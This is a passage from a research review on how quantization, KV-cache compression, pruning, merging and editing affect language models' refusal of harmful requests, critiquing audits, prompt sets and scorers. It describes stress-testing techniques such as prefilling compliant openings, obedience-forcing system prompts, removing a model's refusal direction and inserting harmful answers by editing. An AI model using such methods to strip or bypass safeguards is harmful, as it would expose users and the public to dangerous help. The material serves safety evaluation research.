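Kadadekar also asked whether quality and safety at least tend to move together. The study pairs quality measures with safety measures in 36 ways and computes each correlation separately for each model. In all 36 pairings, the correlation was positive for at least one model and negative for at least one other. Pooling the models can hide this, as in an invented example with three builds of each of two models:

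| | Quality | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, builds 1 to 3 | 80, 78, 76 | 95%, 90%, 85% |
| Model B, builds 1 to 3 | 60, 62, 64 | 70%, 65%, 60% |

Refusal falls in both models, but quality falls with it in model A (a correlation of +1) and rises in model B (a correlation of −1). The correlation across all six builds is still +0.93, because model A is better at both. Someone who relied on that pooled figure to choose among model B's builds would pick the third, which has the highest quality but refuses least.

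The 36 out of 36 result is evidence against a dependable link between quality and safety, but it doesn't establish that the two really move in opposite directions in some models. If they were unrelated, each model's sign would be like a coin flip. Six coins all land the same way only once in 32 tries on average, so about 35 of the 36 pairings would show mixed signs by chance. Kadadekar likewise treats the result as a rough screen and puts more weight on the list of builds.

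### Could faulty builds explain the losses?

Chance is unlikely to explain most of the list. All ten refusal changes are whole multiples of 1/220, which suggests that each build was tested on about 220 prompts. With that many prompts, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two independent refusal rates is at most about 9 points.

The gains in BERTScore are more worrying. Rounding a model's weights should leave its writing about the same or make it slightly worse, so a gain of 8 points suggests that the model is producing a different kind of reply. The software may be the cause. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds in Ollama, and later made and tested the AWQ and GPTQ builds with other software. Chat models are trained with special markers around the user's message, and programs sometimes add them differently or leave them out. Without the markers, a chat model behaves more like a base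 model and may refuse much less, even if the quantization was faultless.

The results fit this explanation fairly well. GGUF's Q4_K_M format also uses about 4 bits per weight, but it changed refusal by at most 2.7 points in any of the six models, based on the main judge model's labels, while AWQ changed it by as much as 56.8 points. AWQ also barely changed the larger Llama model that Al Hakim and colleagues tested on HEx-PHI. This doesn't prove that the builds were faulty, since AWQ and GPTQ might really do more damage to small models. Running the 16-bit originals in the same software as the AWQ and GPTQ builds would settle the question, but the published tables don't include that comparison.

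The three GGUF builds on the list mostly avoid this problem, because their baselines seem to have run in the same program. The Llama Q3_K_S build is doubtful for another reason. By the judge model's labels, no Q3_K_S build changed its refusal rate by more than 8.2 points, so this one would miss the ten-point threshold. That is hard to reconcile with Kadadekar's report that none of the ten builds changed category when a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabeled 11,470 items.

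The cleanest remaining evidence comes from two very coarse Q2_K builds, with losses of 11 and 12 points. They are enough to show that good quality does not always mean preserved refusal. The losses of 55 to 68 points need to be replicated before anyone attributes them to quantization. The study also provides little evidence about larger models, other languages or long conversations. The only published set of harmful requests identified in the study is AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful instructions.

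### The key-value cache audit

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, listed at the ICML 2026 conference, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) report a similar test of a different intervention, storing the key-value cache with fewer bits. They tested eleven models, with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, on 1,894 prompts. A safe model should refuse about 1,100 of these. Of the rest, 541 only test whether a model follows formatting instructions and 250 are harmless requests.

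Their best-known result is that Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals with a 4-bit cache while its perplexity rose by a factor of only 1.03. That percentage counts the AdvBench prompts that the original refused and the compressed model answered. It leaves out changes in the other direction, which the published rates make it possible to work out:

| | 4-bit cache: refused | 4-bit cache: answered | Total |
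|---|---|---|---|
| Original: refused | 278 | 50 | 328 |
| Original: answered | 44 | 148 | 192 |
| Total | 322 | 198 | 520 |

The compressed model stopped refusing 50 prompts and started refusing 44 others, so its refusal rate fell only from 63.1% to 61.9%. Compression clearly made its decisions unstable, since 18% of them changed. But it's misleading to describe a net loss of six refusals as a 15% loss of safety.

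Other models in the audit did lose a lot of refusals overall. The table gives their AdvBench results alongside perplexity.

| Model and cache precision | Perplexity, as a multiple of the original's | Refusal rate, original | Refusal rate, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 1.03 | 63.1% | 61.9% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 3-bit | 1.26 | 91.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 3-bit | 1.52 | 99.0% | 98.3% |
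| Llama-3.1-8B, 3-bit | 4.8 | 93.1% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3-bit | 9.1 | 93.8% | 47.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4-bit | 6,900 | 99.0% | 10.0% |

Perplexity is a poor guide to how much refusal a model has lost. It rose more for Gemma than for Yi, but Yi's refusal rate fell 17 points and Gemma's less than one. Llama refused harmful requests slightly more often even though its perplexity nearly quintupled.

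Still, anyone checking perplexity would have noticed a problem with Qwen and DeepSeek, which had the worst losses in this table. In the AdvBench results, no setting that kept perplexity within 10% of the original's lost more than about 5 points of refusal overall, so a strict perplexity limit would have caught every large loss there. But this pattern was found only after the results were in, for one intervention and one prompt set, so it would need a fresh test before anyone relied on it.

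Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou ran Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM, a program that companies use to serve models, with the cache in an 8-bit format called FP8 e5m2. Refusals fell from 99 to 69 out of 100. This could be a truly silent failure, but the table for this experiment doesn't include perplexity, so it's unclear whether a quality check would have caught the problem.

### What the 20-prompt diagnostic measures

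Their ICML abstract also offers a "20-prompt diagnostic" for choosing a repair, based on an idea about how rounding damages refusal. Each position in a key or value list is called a channel, and some channels vary far more than others. If all channels share one set of sixteen rounding levels and the widest runs from 0 to 30, the levels are 2 apart. A channel that varies only between 0 and 0.9 is then always rounded to 0, which erases any information it held about the request. With its own sixteen levels, spaced 0.06 apart, the channel would keep most of that information.

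The diagnostic compares these two ways of rounding at the layer where compression does the most damage:

per-channel reduction = 1 − (refusals lost with separate levels ÷ refusals lost with shared levels)

If shared levels turn ten refusals into answers and separate levels turn only two, the reduction is 80%. A large reduction suggests that finer rounding will help, while a small one suggests that the damaged layers should stay at 16 bits. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, a companion paper by the same researchers, attributes the differences between models to their later training rather than their architecture.

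Some of the repairs restored nearly all of the lost refusals. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B answered 90.3% of the AdvBench prompts it had originally refused. Keeping the first two layers at 16 bits cut that to 1.9%. For Gemma-2-9B with a 2-bit cache, giving each group of 64 channels its own levels cut the figure from 91.8% to 2.7%.

The diagnostic is itself a safety test, though, rather than a substitute for one, because it sends the model harmful prompts and counts how many refusals disappear. In practice it needs at least 50 prompts, rather than 20, to find the most damaged layer. The counts can also be very small. Gemma's score of 100% means that the number of lost refusals fell from about three to zero. The method is useful for choosing a repair, but it can't establish that the repaired model is as safe as the original.

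### The refusal direction after compression

Quality scores don't measure refusal, so it seems reasonable to look inside the model for something closer to it, such as the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) computed this direction for two Llama chat models before and after compression, by subtracting each model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average activations on harmful ones. They then compared the original and compressed models' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

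The table lists those similarities beside the harmful-compliance rates, which were scored with a list of refusal phrases on 100 AdvBench prompts. Wanda, a pruning method that takes activations into account, used either safety or general examples as calibration data.

| Model and compression | Cosine similarity | Harmful compliance, original | Harmful compliance, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, pruned by weight size | 0.34 | 16% | 60% |
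| Llama-2-7B, Wanda (safety data) | 0.35 | 16% | 17% |
| Llama-2-7B, Wanda (general data) | 0.54 | 16% | 17% |
| Llama-3-8B, Wanda (safety data) | 0.73 | 1% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B, Wanda (general data) | 0.90 | 1% | 4% |
| Both models, quantized (8-bit and AWQ) | 0.99 or higher | 16% and 1% | Not reported |

Chhabra and Khalili conclude that quantized models are safer than pruned ones because quantization preserves the refusal direction, but their results only weakly support this. The first two models in the table have almost the same similarity, yet one became far less safe on these prompts and the other barely changed. The table also has no compliance rates for the quantized models, so it can't show that a similarity of 0.99 goes with preserved refusal.

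The method may also explain some of the low similarities. For each model, Chhabra and Khalili selected the layer and token position where the direction controlled refusal best. In four of the five pruned models, the layer or token position differed from the original model's. Directions from different places in a network can differ even in an undamaged model. The fifth pruned model, whose direction came from the same layer and position as the original's, had the highest similarity, 0.90.

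Kadadekar looked for warning signs inside the AWQ and GPTQ builds with four probes. The first measured how uncertain the model was about its first token, the second compared refusal directions, and the third measured changes in the model's confidence. None of these three separated the hidden dangers from the other builds. The fourth showed that quantization caused 1.39 times as much error in neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts as in other neurons. But the excess was about as large in the safe builds as in the dangerous ones, so this probe didn't separate them either.

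Only a very good probe would stand out in a sample of eleven compressed builds, so these null results don't prove that the probes are useless. The most striking case is the refusal direction, whose similarity to the original stayed above 0.97 in every build, including those that lost more than half their refusals. But if the software caused those losses, the weights may have been fine, and the high similarity would be unsurprising.

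### How a direction can survive while behavior changes

Even without a software fault, a model can keep its refusal direction yet stop refusing many prompts. Cosine similarity measures only the angle between two directions, but refusal also depends on how far a prompt moves the activations along the refusal direction and how far they must move to trigger a refusal.

Suppose a model refuses whenever a prompt moves its activations more than 5 units along the refusal direction. Four harmful prompts score 9.0, 7.0, 5.5 and 5.2, so the model refuses all four. Rounding then lowers every harmful prompt's score by 0.6 and leaves harmless prompts unchanged. The new scores are 8.4, 6.4, 4.9 and 4.6, so the model now answers two of the four. The difference between the harmful and harmless averages is slightly shorter but points in exactly the same direction, so its cosine similarity with the original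 difference is 1.00 even though the model has lost half its refusals.

The later layers, which turn those activations into a refusal, can also change while the direction stays the same. And two vectors with a similarity of 0.97 differ more than it may seem, because the part of one that is perpendicular to the other is 24% of its length.

This fits a broader account of quantization in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues. The paper distinguishes a milder failure, in which a model's patterns of computation stay intact but lose precision as errors build up, from an outright collapse, which 2-bit rounding can cause. Comparing directions may detect a collapse but miss a loss of precision large enough to change how the model responds to borderline requests.

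### Measuring whether a model recognizes danger

*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov et al., 2026) uses a technique that estimates which words a model's activations make it ready to say, even if it never says them. The space of such words is called J-space. At the last token of the prompt, before any reply begins, the paper takes the 100 top-ranked words at each layer and counts how many are on a fixed list of words related to refusal, risk and illegality.

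They did this for 313 harmful prompts and 320 harmless prompts with alarming wording. Their safety score is the probability that a random harmful prompt produces more of the listed words than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Four of the six models scored about 0.97 or higher at full precision. A version of Qwen3-4B with its refusal direction removed scored 0.59, and 90% of its replies to the harmful prompts were harmful.

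So the score can detect when someone has deliberately removed a model's refusal, but it is much less informative about ordinary differences between models, because a model can recognize a dangerous request and still answer it. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B had nearly identical scores, but their rates of harmful replies were 2.2% and 6.7%.

To allow for this, Prosvirnin and colleagues built a second score from words that signal willingness to help. They combined the two into a margin:

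margin = safety score − (willingness score − 0.5)

With 4-bit weights, the margin fell for all three ordinary Qwen models, while the share of harmful replies stayed level or fell.

| Model | Change in margin at 4 bits | Harmful replies, 16-bit | Harmful replies, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.088 | 20.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.052 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.044 | 6.7% | 5.4% |

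Prosvirnin and colleagues present a reduced margin as an early warning of damage that hasn't yet appeared in the model's replies, but it could equally be a false alarm. Testing whether models with reduced margins are easier to jailbreak would help decide between these readings. The study didn't test this, because it only sent the harmful prompts as written. The evidence so far doesn't justify rejecting or approving a model based on its margin.

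### Using indirect measures for triage

Indirect measures can still help decide what to test first. A group with twenty quantized versions of a model might run the most thorough safety tests on the versions that look most suspicious on these measures. For this purpose, a measure only has to rank the versions better than chance, and a false alarm results in some extra testing.

Kadadekar's refusal-template index is meant for this purpose. It tracks the stock phrases that open most refusals, because the builds that lost refusals also tended to vary their openings more. The index combines the changes in four features: the share of refusals that use the most common opening, the proportion of distinct openings, how evenly the openings are spread, and the average length of a refusal. Each change, ignoring its sign, is rescaled to a value φ between 0 and 1 across the study's builds, and the index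 is a weighted sum:

index = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

The index gives more weight to features that correlated more strongly with loss of refusal. In the GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B, for example, the share of the most common opening fell by 33.5 points and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. That build's index was 0.43, and Kadadekar counts anything below 0.10 as low risk.

Of the 45 compressed builds, 23 fell below that line, and none of those was a hidden or near-hidden danger, so the index flagged all ten dangerous builds for further testing. The proportion of distinct openings alone flagged nine of the ten, and the change in refusal rate alone flagged eight. The last figure is puzzling, because a fall in refusal rate is part of the definition of a dangerous build.

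Catching all ten is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kadadekar chose the features, weights and cutoff using the same 45 builds. As a check, Kadadekar recalculated the weights 45 times, each time leaving out one build and then scoring it, and the index still caught all ten. But the features and cutoff stayed fixed, and when a model's GPTQ build was left out, its AWQ build was usually still among those used to set the weights. Leaving out every build of a model at once would have been a harder test. Kadadekar says the index needs recalibration before use in another setting.

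A much simpler rule, which requires only the name of the format, does just as well on these builds. Flagging every AWQ and GPTQ build, and every GGUF build at Q3_K_S or Q2_K, also catches all ten and leaves 22 builds as low risk. This rule also benefits from hindsight, but it shows that a perfect score is easy to reach on this data.

The index also saves little work, because it needs the model's replies to harmful prompts, and scoring those replies for safety is a small extra step. The J-space measurement could save more work because it needs no replies, although it has to be calibrated for each model first. Even so, Prosvirnin and colleagues say that passing their screen "is not a safety certification" and only qualifies a model for behavioral testing.

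## Refusal rates on fixed harmful prompts

Quality scores and activations can't replace a model's replies, so researchers who check safety usually send the model a list of harmful requests and count how many it refuses. In this fixed-prompt test, every model receives the same written prompts, once each. The test is easy to run and repeat, but the results depend heavily on details that papers often mention only in an appendix.

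### How the test works

The test software wraps each harmful prompt, such as a request for a phishing email, in the model's chat template, the special markers around a user's message. It may also add a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before that message. The model writes a reply up to a maximum length, choosing either the most probable token at each step (greedy decoding) or a random token in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). A scorer labels each reply, and the researchers compare the harmful-compliance rates of the original and modified models.

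The system prompt alone can push a model towards compliance. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested many of its quantized models with a system prompt that ends "Make sure you always execute users' instructions." *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) gave the model five worked examples before each prompt because its replies were more coherent that way.

The limit on reply length also affects how replies are labeled. In the main tests, Kaya stopped replies at 128 tokens, and in one of those tests 85% of a 4-bit model's replies reached that limit. Many of them opened with something like a refusal, began to comply, and were cut off at about that point, so their label depended on whether the scorer counted the start of an answer as compliance.

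Some replies are neither refusals nor answers. When Al Hakim and colleagues quantized Gemma-7B with SmoothQuant, its share of unsafe replies to English MultiJail prompts fell from 6.9% to zero. The share of safe replies also fell to zero, because 99.8% of the output was invalid. Reporting only the harmful-compliance rate would have made this look like a perfect score.

### The common prompt sets

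AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released in 2023, has 520 instructions on threats, misinformation, discrimination, cybercrime and similar subjects, most of them bluntly worded. HEx-PHI has 330 prompts, sorted by the kinds of use AI companies' policies forbid. HarmBench, from 2024, is meant to have broader coverage, and He and colleagues used 410 of its prompts for MergeBench. DirectHarm's 400 prompts come from research on fine-tuning and focus on requests that fine-tuned models tended to answer. SORRY-Bench, published in 2025, has 450 prompts in the version Agnihotri and colleagues used.

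These sets differ greatly in difficulty. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested three small chat models on several of the sets before modifying the models. The table gives the harmful-compliance rates.

| Original model | AdvBench | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0% | 12.2% | 26.7% |
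| Gemma-2-2B | 0.0% | 11.6% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 17.7% | 36.3% |

Part of the gap comes from scoring, since each of the two harder sets has its own scorer, and part comes from requests that reasonable people might not want a model to refuse, such as the SORRY-Bench prompt "Insult me in the meanest way possible." A high rate on SORRY-Bench is therefore less alarming than the same rate on AdvBench.

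HEx-PHI and DirectHarm seem to fall in between, since Djuhera and colleagues measured rates of 7.9% and 11.3% on them for the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

### Quantized models

Chen, Zhang and colleagues varied the quantization method, the number of bits and the calibration data. Three of their four methods, AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA, also fine-tune the model on sample data, which they call the assisting dataset. For this dataset, they tried ordinary conversations, ten examples that teach obedience without explicit harm, and ten harmful instructions with harmful answers. Before quantization, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 0.3% of the AdvBench prompts.

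| Method | Ordinary data, 8-bit | Ordinary data, 4-bit | Ordinary data, 2-bit | Obedience data, 4-bit | Harmful data, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% | 40.1% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% | 36.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% | 82.0% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that every quantization technique they tested weakens safety, but their results are better evidence about the effect of fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned the 16-bit model on the same two kinds of risky data without quantizing it, its rate rose to 68.2% with the obedience examples and 50.0% with the harmful ones. So well over half of the damage in the last two columns would probably have happened without quantization. With ordinary data, going from 8 bits to 4 added less than two points, while the 8-bit models were already between 14.8 and 41.4 points above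 the original. Bit width seems to matter much more below 4 bits.

The researchers also tested the models trained on the obedience data with a different system prompt, which ordered the model to be "absolutely obedient", so those figures combine the effects of the training data and the test prompt. Their appendix also describes testing the original model with system prompts meant to produce safe replies. If the 0.3% came from that setup, the first column is not a like-for-like comparison either.

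AWQ, the fourth method, involves no fine-tuning. *Q-resafe* reports a rate of 42.4% for it at 4 bits, but this isn't directly comparable with 0.3% because it comes from a test with altered sampling settings, under which the original already complied with 18% to 30% of the prompts. Within each setting, 4-bit AWQ raised the rate by between 4.5 and 17.3 points, which is still a substantial loss. Oddly, 8-bit AWQ did nearly as badly, with increases of up to 16 points, although none of the 8-bit builds in Kaya's main tests moved the rate by more than 1.3 points.

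Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, avoided most of these problems by holding the test constant. They began with XSafety, a set of safety questions, and found that many of its English prompts were vague enough to be read as harmless. They asked GPT-4o ten times per prompt how likely a model would be to refuse it, dropped prompts that averaged below 50 out of 100, and checked the rest by hand. The resulting set, OpenSafetyMini, has 1,067 prompts. The table shows the share of replies that a judge model rated safe. The judge agreed with human labels 92% of the time.

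| Build | Llama-3.1-8B, XSafety | Llama-3.1-8B, OpenSafetyMini | Mistral-7B, XSafety | Mistral-7B, OpenSafetyMini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.8% | 93.1% | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 93.2% | 89.5% | 89.9% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.2% | 93.3% | 83.2% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 89.3% | 84.4% | 89.8% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 91.5% | 89.0% | 87.5% | 77.9% |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 85.1% | 84.3% | 83.0% | 70.1% |

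QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama but the least safe for Mistral. Methods that used more bits were not always safer, since Llama was safer with 2-bit AQLM than with 4-bit QuIP#. This version of the audit covers 24 settings. According to Kaya, it has since grown to 66 quantized variants, and still no method is consistently the safest.

Five linguists also labeled replies from some of the Llama builds, using an "error" category for gibberish and repetition. With 2-bit QuIP#, safe replies fell from 90.6% to 78.8%. Unsafe replies rose from 7.4% to 13.5%, which accounts for about half of that drop, and errors account for nearly all the rest.

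Agnihotri and colleagues quantized a single model, Qwen3-4B, and found that it complied with fewer harmful prompts in some formats and more in another. It complied with 14.7% of SORRY-Bench prompts at full precision, 13.3% in an 8-bit format, 11.0% with AWQ and 19.0% in INT4, a 4-bit format. On 300 prompts, the increase under INT4 is only 13 replies, which could be chance. But in a second run, with 426 prompts and a different scorer, compliance rose by more, from 35.9% to 44.1%, so INT4 probably does weaken the model's refusals.

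The result for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B looks much worse, with compliance rising from 56.7% to 77.6% under INT4. A separate check marked 42% of the INT4 model's replies as incoherent because they kept repeating the same phrases. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 19% of all replies were both repetitive and scored as compliant. Repetitive text can still be harmful, but the model's coding score also fell from 41% to 9%, so the 21-point rise in compliance can't be read simply as a loss of refusal.

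At very low precision, the chat format may be a weak point. Park, Kim and Lee (2026) study this in *Quantization Breaks the Format*. According to Kaya's summary, they started the model's replies with compliant text in GGUF builds, and the failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. A refusal rate alone can't show whether coarse rounding made a model less responsive to the template's markers or the program left the markers out. That software fault may explain Kadadekar's largest losses.

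### Pruned, merged and edited models

Pruning results depend heavily on the model. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) concludes that compression "systematically degrades guardrails", and describes rapid failures in some small models after their smallest weights were removed. But in the same tests, Gemma-2-2B's safety fell by at most 2%, even with a fifth of its weights removed.

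Hammoud and colleagues showed in 2024 that merging one misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise the safety of the result, according to *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026). The choice of merging rule also matters when one of the merged models is a safety specialist. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026), merges of models with 4 billion weights refused at most 25% of HarmBench prompts with simple averaging, 50% with task arithmetic and 68.5% with TIES. A method that added models one at a time, keeping those that raised accuracy, reached 23%. The paper suggests that this method may drop the safety specialist whenever the specialist lowers accuracy.

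*Asymmetric Collapse* describes a failure that a test using only harmful prompts would miss, because a model that refuses everything would score 100%. The paper merges a model trained to classify requests as harmful or harmless with one trained to refuse everything. The merged model still refuses but mostly loses the ability to classify, because the task vector for refusal is four to five times as large as the one for classification in each layer.

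The studies of edited models are older and address different questions. In *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) used ROME to insert a single harmful question and its harmful answer into Llama-2-7B-Chat. They then asked the edited model other harmful questions, some on the same topic and some on others, and had GPT-4 label the replies.

| Topic of the edit | Unethical replies, same topic | Unethical replies, other topics |
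|---|---|---|
| Fake news and propaganda | 30.1% → 66.0% | 30.4% → 34.5% |
| Hate speech and discrimination | 24.6% → 53.4% | 35.4% → 38.1% |
| Technology for weapons | 35.3% → 74.3% | 26.4% → 28.5% |

On HarmfulQA, an existing set with milder topics, the changes were smaller and went in both directions. The edits in the table were harmful, so the results are weak evidence about harmless edits such as correcting the name of a chief executive. They do show that damage can be confined to one topic, which a general prompt set can obscure. If one prompt in twenty concerned fake news, the 36-point jump there would add less than two points to the overall rate.

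In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested ordinary factual edits, with up to 1,000 in the safety tests. They conclude that even a few dozen edits can compromise safety. They measured safety by accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, which has the model classify statements about social groups. The table gives Llama-2-7B-Chat's scores on both tests and on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, after editing with ROME.

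| Number of edits | MMLU | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.2% | 30.2% | 51.8% |
| 20 | 44.2% | 29.1% | 48.7% |
| 50 | 27.0% | 25.0% | 49.6% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 29.7% | 51.4% |

After 100 edits, the model could no longer answer an exam question, but both "safety" scores had almost returned to normal. Li and colleagues attributed this pattern to the disruption of the model's knowledge. Two ToxiGen scores, 43.3% and 56.7%, also recur among the heavily edited models. They add up to 100%, as expected if some broken models always gave one answer and others always gave the opposite one. The 56.7% score is higher than that of any unedited model in the study. The 43.3% score is almost identical to the 43.2% that Hu and colleagues reported for their Gemma base model and several of its merges, which strengthens the suspicion that those models also gave a single answer.

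A more basic reason not to treat multiple-choice tests as refusal tests is that removing a model's refusal direction can leave its score unchanged. Kharinaev and colleagues included a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose refusal direction had been deliberately removed. It averaged 73.9% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice exam about safety, the same as the original model.

Neither of these editing studies measured refusal before and after harmless factual edits, nor did Fang and colleagues or Sugawara and Okada. A claim that such edits preserve refusal would need that comparison as evidence.

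### Why audits disagree about the direction

One audit may find that 4-bit quantization lowers refusal rates and another that it raises them, and both can be correct, partly because the effect varies by model. In Al Hakim and colleagues' tests on English MultiJail prompts, AWQ raised the share of safe replies by 0.7 points for Gemma-7B and lowered it by 2.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou also found differences between models when they stored the key-value cache with fewer bits. Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals collapsed at 6 bits, while Llama's and Gemma's did not collapse until 2 bits.

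The specific build matters as well, and Kaya tested why. Let W be the original weights and E the rounding error of a 4-bit build, so that the build has weights W + E. Kaya also made models with weights

W + cE

for values of c from −1 to 2. At c = −1, every weight moves by the same amount as in the real build, but in the opposite direction. Other versions shuffled the entries of E or replaced them with random noise of the same size.

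The 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. Half the real rounding error lowered the rate by 5.8 points, and the change grew roughly in proportion to the size of the error. Reversing the error reversed the estimated effect. Shuffled and random versions of the error changed the models' compliance rates by up to several points in either direction, but these changes averaged close to zero. The change therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding errors, and two quantizers that leave different patterns can move the same model's compliance rate in different directions.

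The measured effect of compression can depend on the prompts, even for a single compressed model. When Kaya forced the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued the harmful reply 6.2 percentage points more often than the original model. On the jailbreak prompts, where the model chose its own opening, it complied 2.3 points less often than the original, which could be noise. Llama showed no shift with the forced openings.

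Templates are another source of disagreement. Kaya fixed the date in Llama's template so that every run would use the same text. Budathoki and colleagues trained small models to imitate larger ones on harmless data and tested all of them with the standard chat template. Gemma's compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 16.0% to 51.4% when the training data also used that template, but only to 19.2% when the same data was in plain text. Someone comparing two fine-tuned or merged models could easily attribute a difference like this to the method.

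Kaya's explanation is based on three small models, so it may not account for every conflict between audits. But it does mean a result for "4-bit quantization" applies mainly to the builds and prompts that produced it.

### How an easy set hides a loss

A model that refuses 99% of a prompt set may refuse those prompts so firmly that moderately weakening its safety changes none of its answers, even though the refusal rate has plenty of room to fall.

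The numbers in this example are invented. As in the earlier illustration, a model refuses whenever a prompt moves its activations more than 5 units along the refusal direction, and an intervention reduces that movement by 0.6 units for every prompt. Each set has 100 prompts.

| Original score | Easy set | Harder set | Original model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5.6 | 99 prompts | 65 prompts | Refuses | Refuses |
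| Between 5 and 5.6 | 0 prompts | 15 prompts | Refuses | Answers |
| Below 5 | 1 prompt | 20 prompts | Answers | Answers |
| **Refusal rate** | | | 99% easy, 80% harder | 99% easy, 65% harder |

The intervention did the same thing to every prompt, but only the harder set had any near the threshold.

Real models behave similarly. After Budathoki and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B with the chat template, its compliance rose from 0% to 4% on AdvBench but by 35 points on SORRY-Bench. Llama-3.2-3B went from 3% to 5% on AdvBench and from 12% to 40% on HarmBench. Testing only on AdvBench would have shown a minor change in both models. Relying on a single harder set would also be a mistake, because Llama's compliance rose by only 4 points on SORRY-Bench and Gemma's by only 8 on HarmBench.

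A set can also be insensitive because many of its prompts have safe answers. Testing the Llama model without its refusal direction is a simple check for this, since a useful set should show a large loss. The share of safe replies fell by only about 10 points on XSafety, from 93.8% to 83.3%, but by about 30 on OpenSafetyMini, from 93.1% to 63.3%. The original model scored about the same on both sets, so researchers could not have told from its scores alone which set was better at detecting a loss. The check takes one extra run, and researchers could do it for any prompt set before trusting a null result.

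### Prompts that the method has already seen

A prompt set is also less informative if the researchers used it to build the model they are testing. Chen, Zhang and colleagues took their harmful examples from AdvBench and then measured harmful compliance on it. For the quantizers that learned from harmful answers, this overlap could make the loss of safety look larger than it would on unfamiliar requests.

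For their repair method, also called Q-resafe, the overlap has the opposite effect and can inflate the refusal rate. The method sends each calibration prompt to both the original and the quantized model, then trains the quantized model to prefer the original's reply. In one experiment, 100 of the calibration prompts were harmful examples. If all of them came from AdvBench's 520 prompts and stayed in the test, they made up 19% of it. If the repaired model then refused all 100 and 85% of the other 420, its overall refusal rate would be 88%, three points higher than its rate on the prompts it wasn't trained on. The true inflation could be larger, because training on some AdvBench prompts probably helps most with others written in the same style.

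Q-resafe's results are more convincing when it repairs the model with ordinary conversations, because these contain no AdvBench prompts that could leak from the test into the repair data. The repaired 4-bit model's harmful-compliance rate was 1.8%, compared with 16.9% to 42.3% for the three methods that fine-tune on the same kind of data. However, AdvBench is the easiest of the common prompt sets.

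Researchers can get a flattering result without training on the test prompts if they use those prompts to choose a threshold or a favorite result, as with the merging settings that Djuhera and colleagues explored on DirectHarm. Kaya guarded against this by exploring 200 jailbreak prompts first and then testing on 400 others. On the first 200, the 4-bit Qwen3-4B seemed to comply much more often than its original, while Llama's compliance fell by about the same amount. On the new prompts, Llama's decrease held up, but Qwen3-4B's increase shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

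Even with a new and difficult prompt set, evaluators normally make each request once, in one wording, and accept the first refusal. In a plain refusal test of Qwen2.5-3B, Kaya found that the original almost never complied with harmful requests and that the 4-bit copy differed only slightly. But when Kaya started each reply with eight tokens of a compliant answer, 18.0% of the original's replies were judged harmful, compared with 24.2% of the copy's.

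## Who or what decides that a reply is unsafe

Before researchers can report any of the rates in the previous section, a scorer has to label hundreds or thousands of replies as safe or unsafe. Scorers often disagree about which replies count as unsafe.

### Four kinds of scorer

A keyword list is the scorer that takes the least compute. It searches each reply for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and counts every reply without one as a failure, including nonsense and harmless changes of subject. The list in *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), a study of small models with some layers removed, at first missed refusals because of a single character, the curly apostrophe that Llama-3.2 uses. After the researchers fixed this, the list's verdicts matched a person's on 92% of 240 replies.

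A trained classifier is a language model fine-tuned on labeled examples, and what it counts as a failure depends on those examples. Llama Guard 3 was trained using a list of hazards, such as crimes, defamation and privacy violations, and flags replies that fall under them. The classifier released with SORRY-Bench was trained on 2,640 human-labeled requests and replies. It flags a reply only if the reply could directly help with the request.

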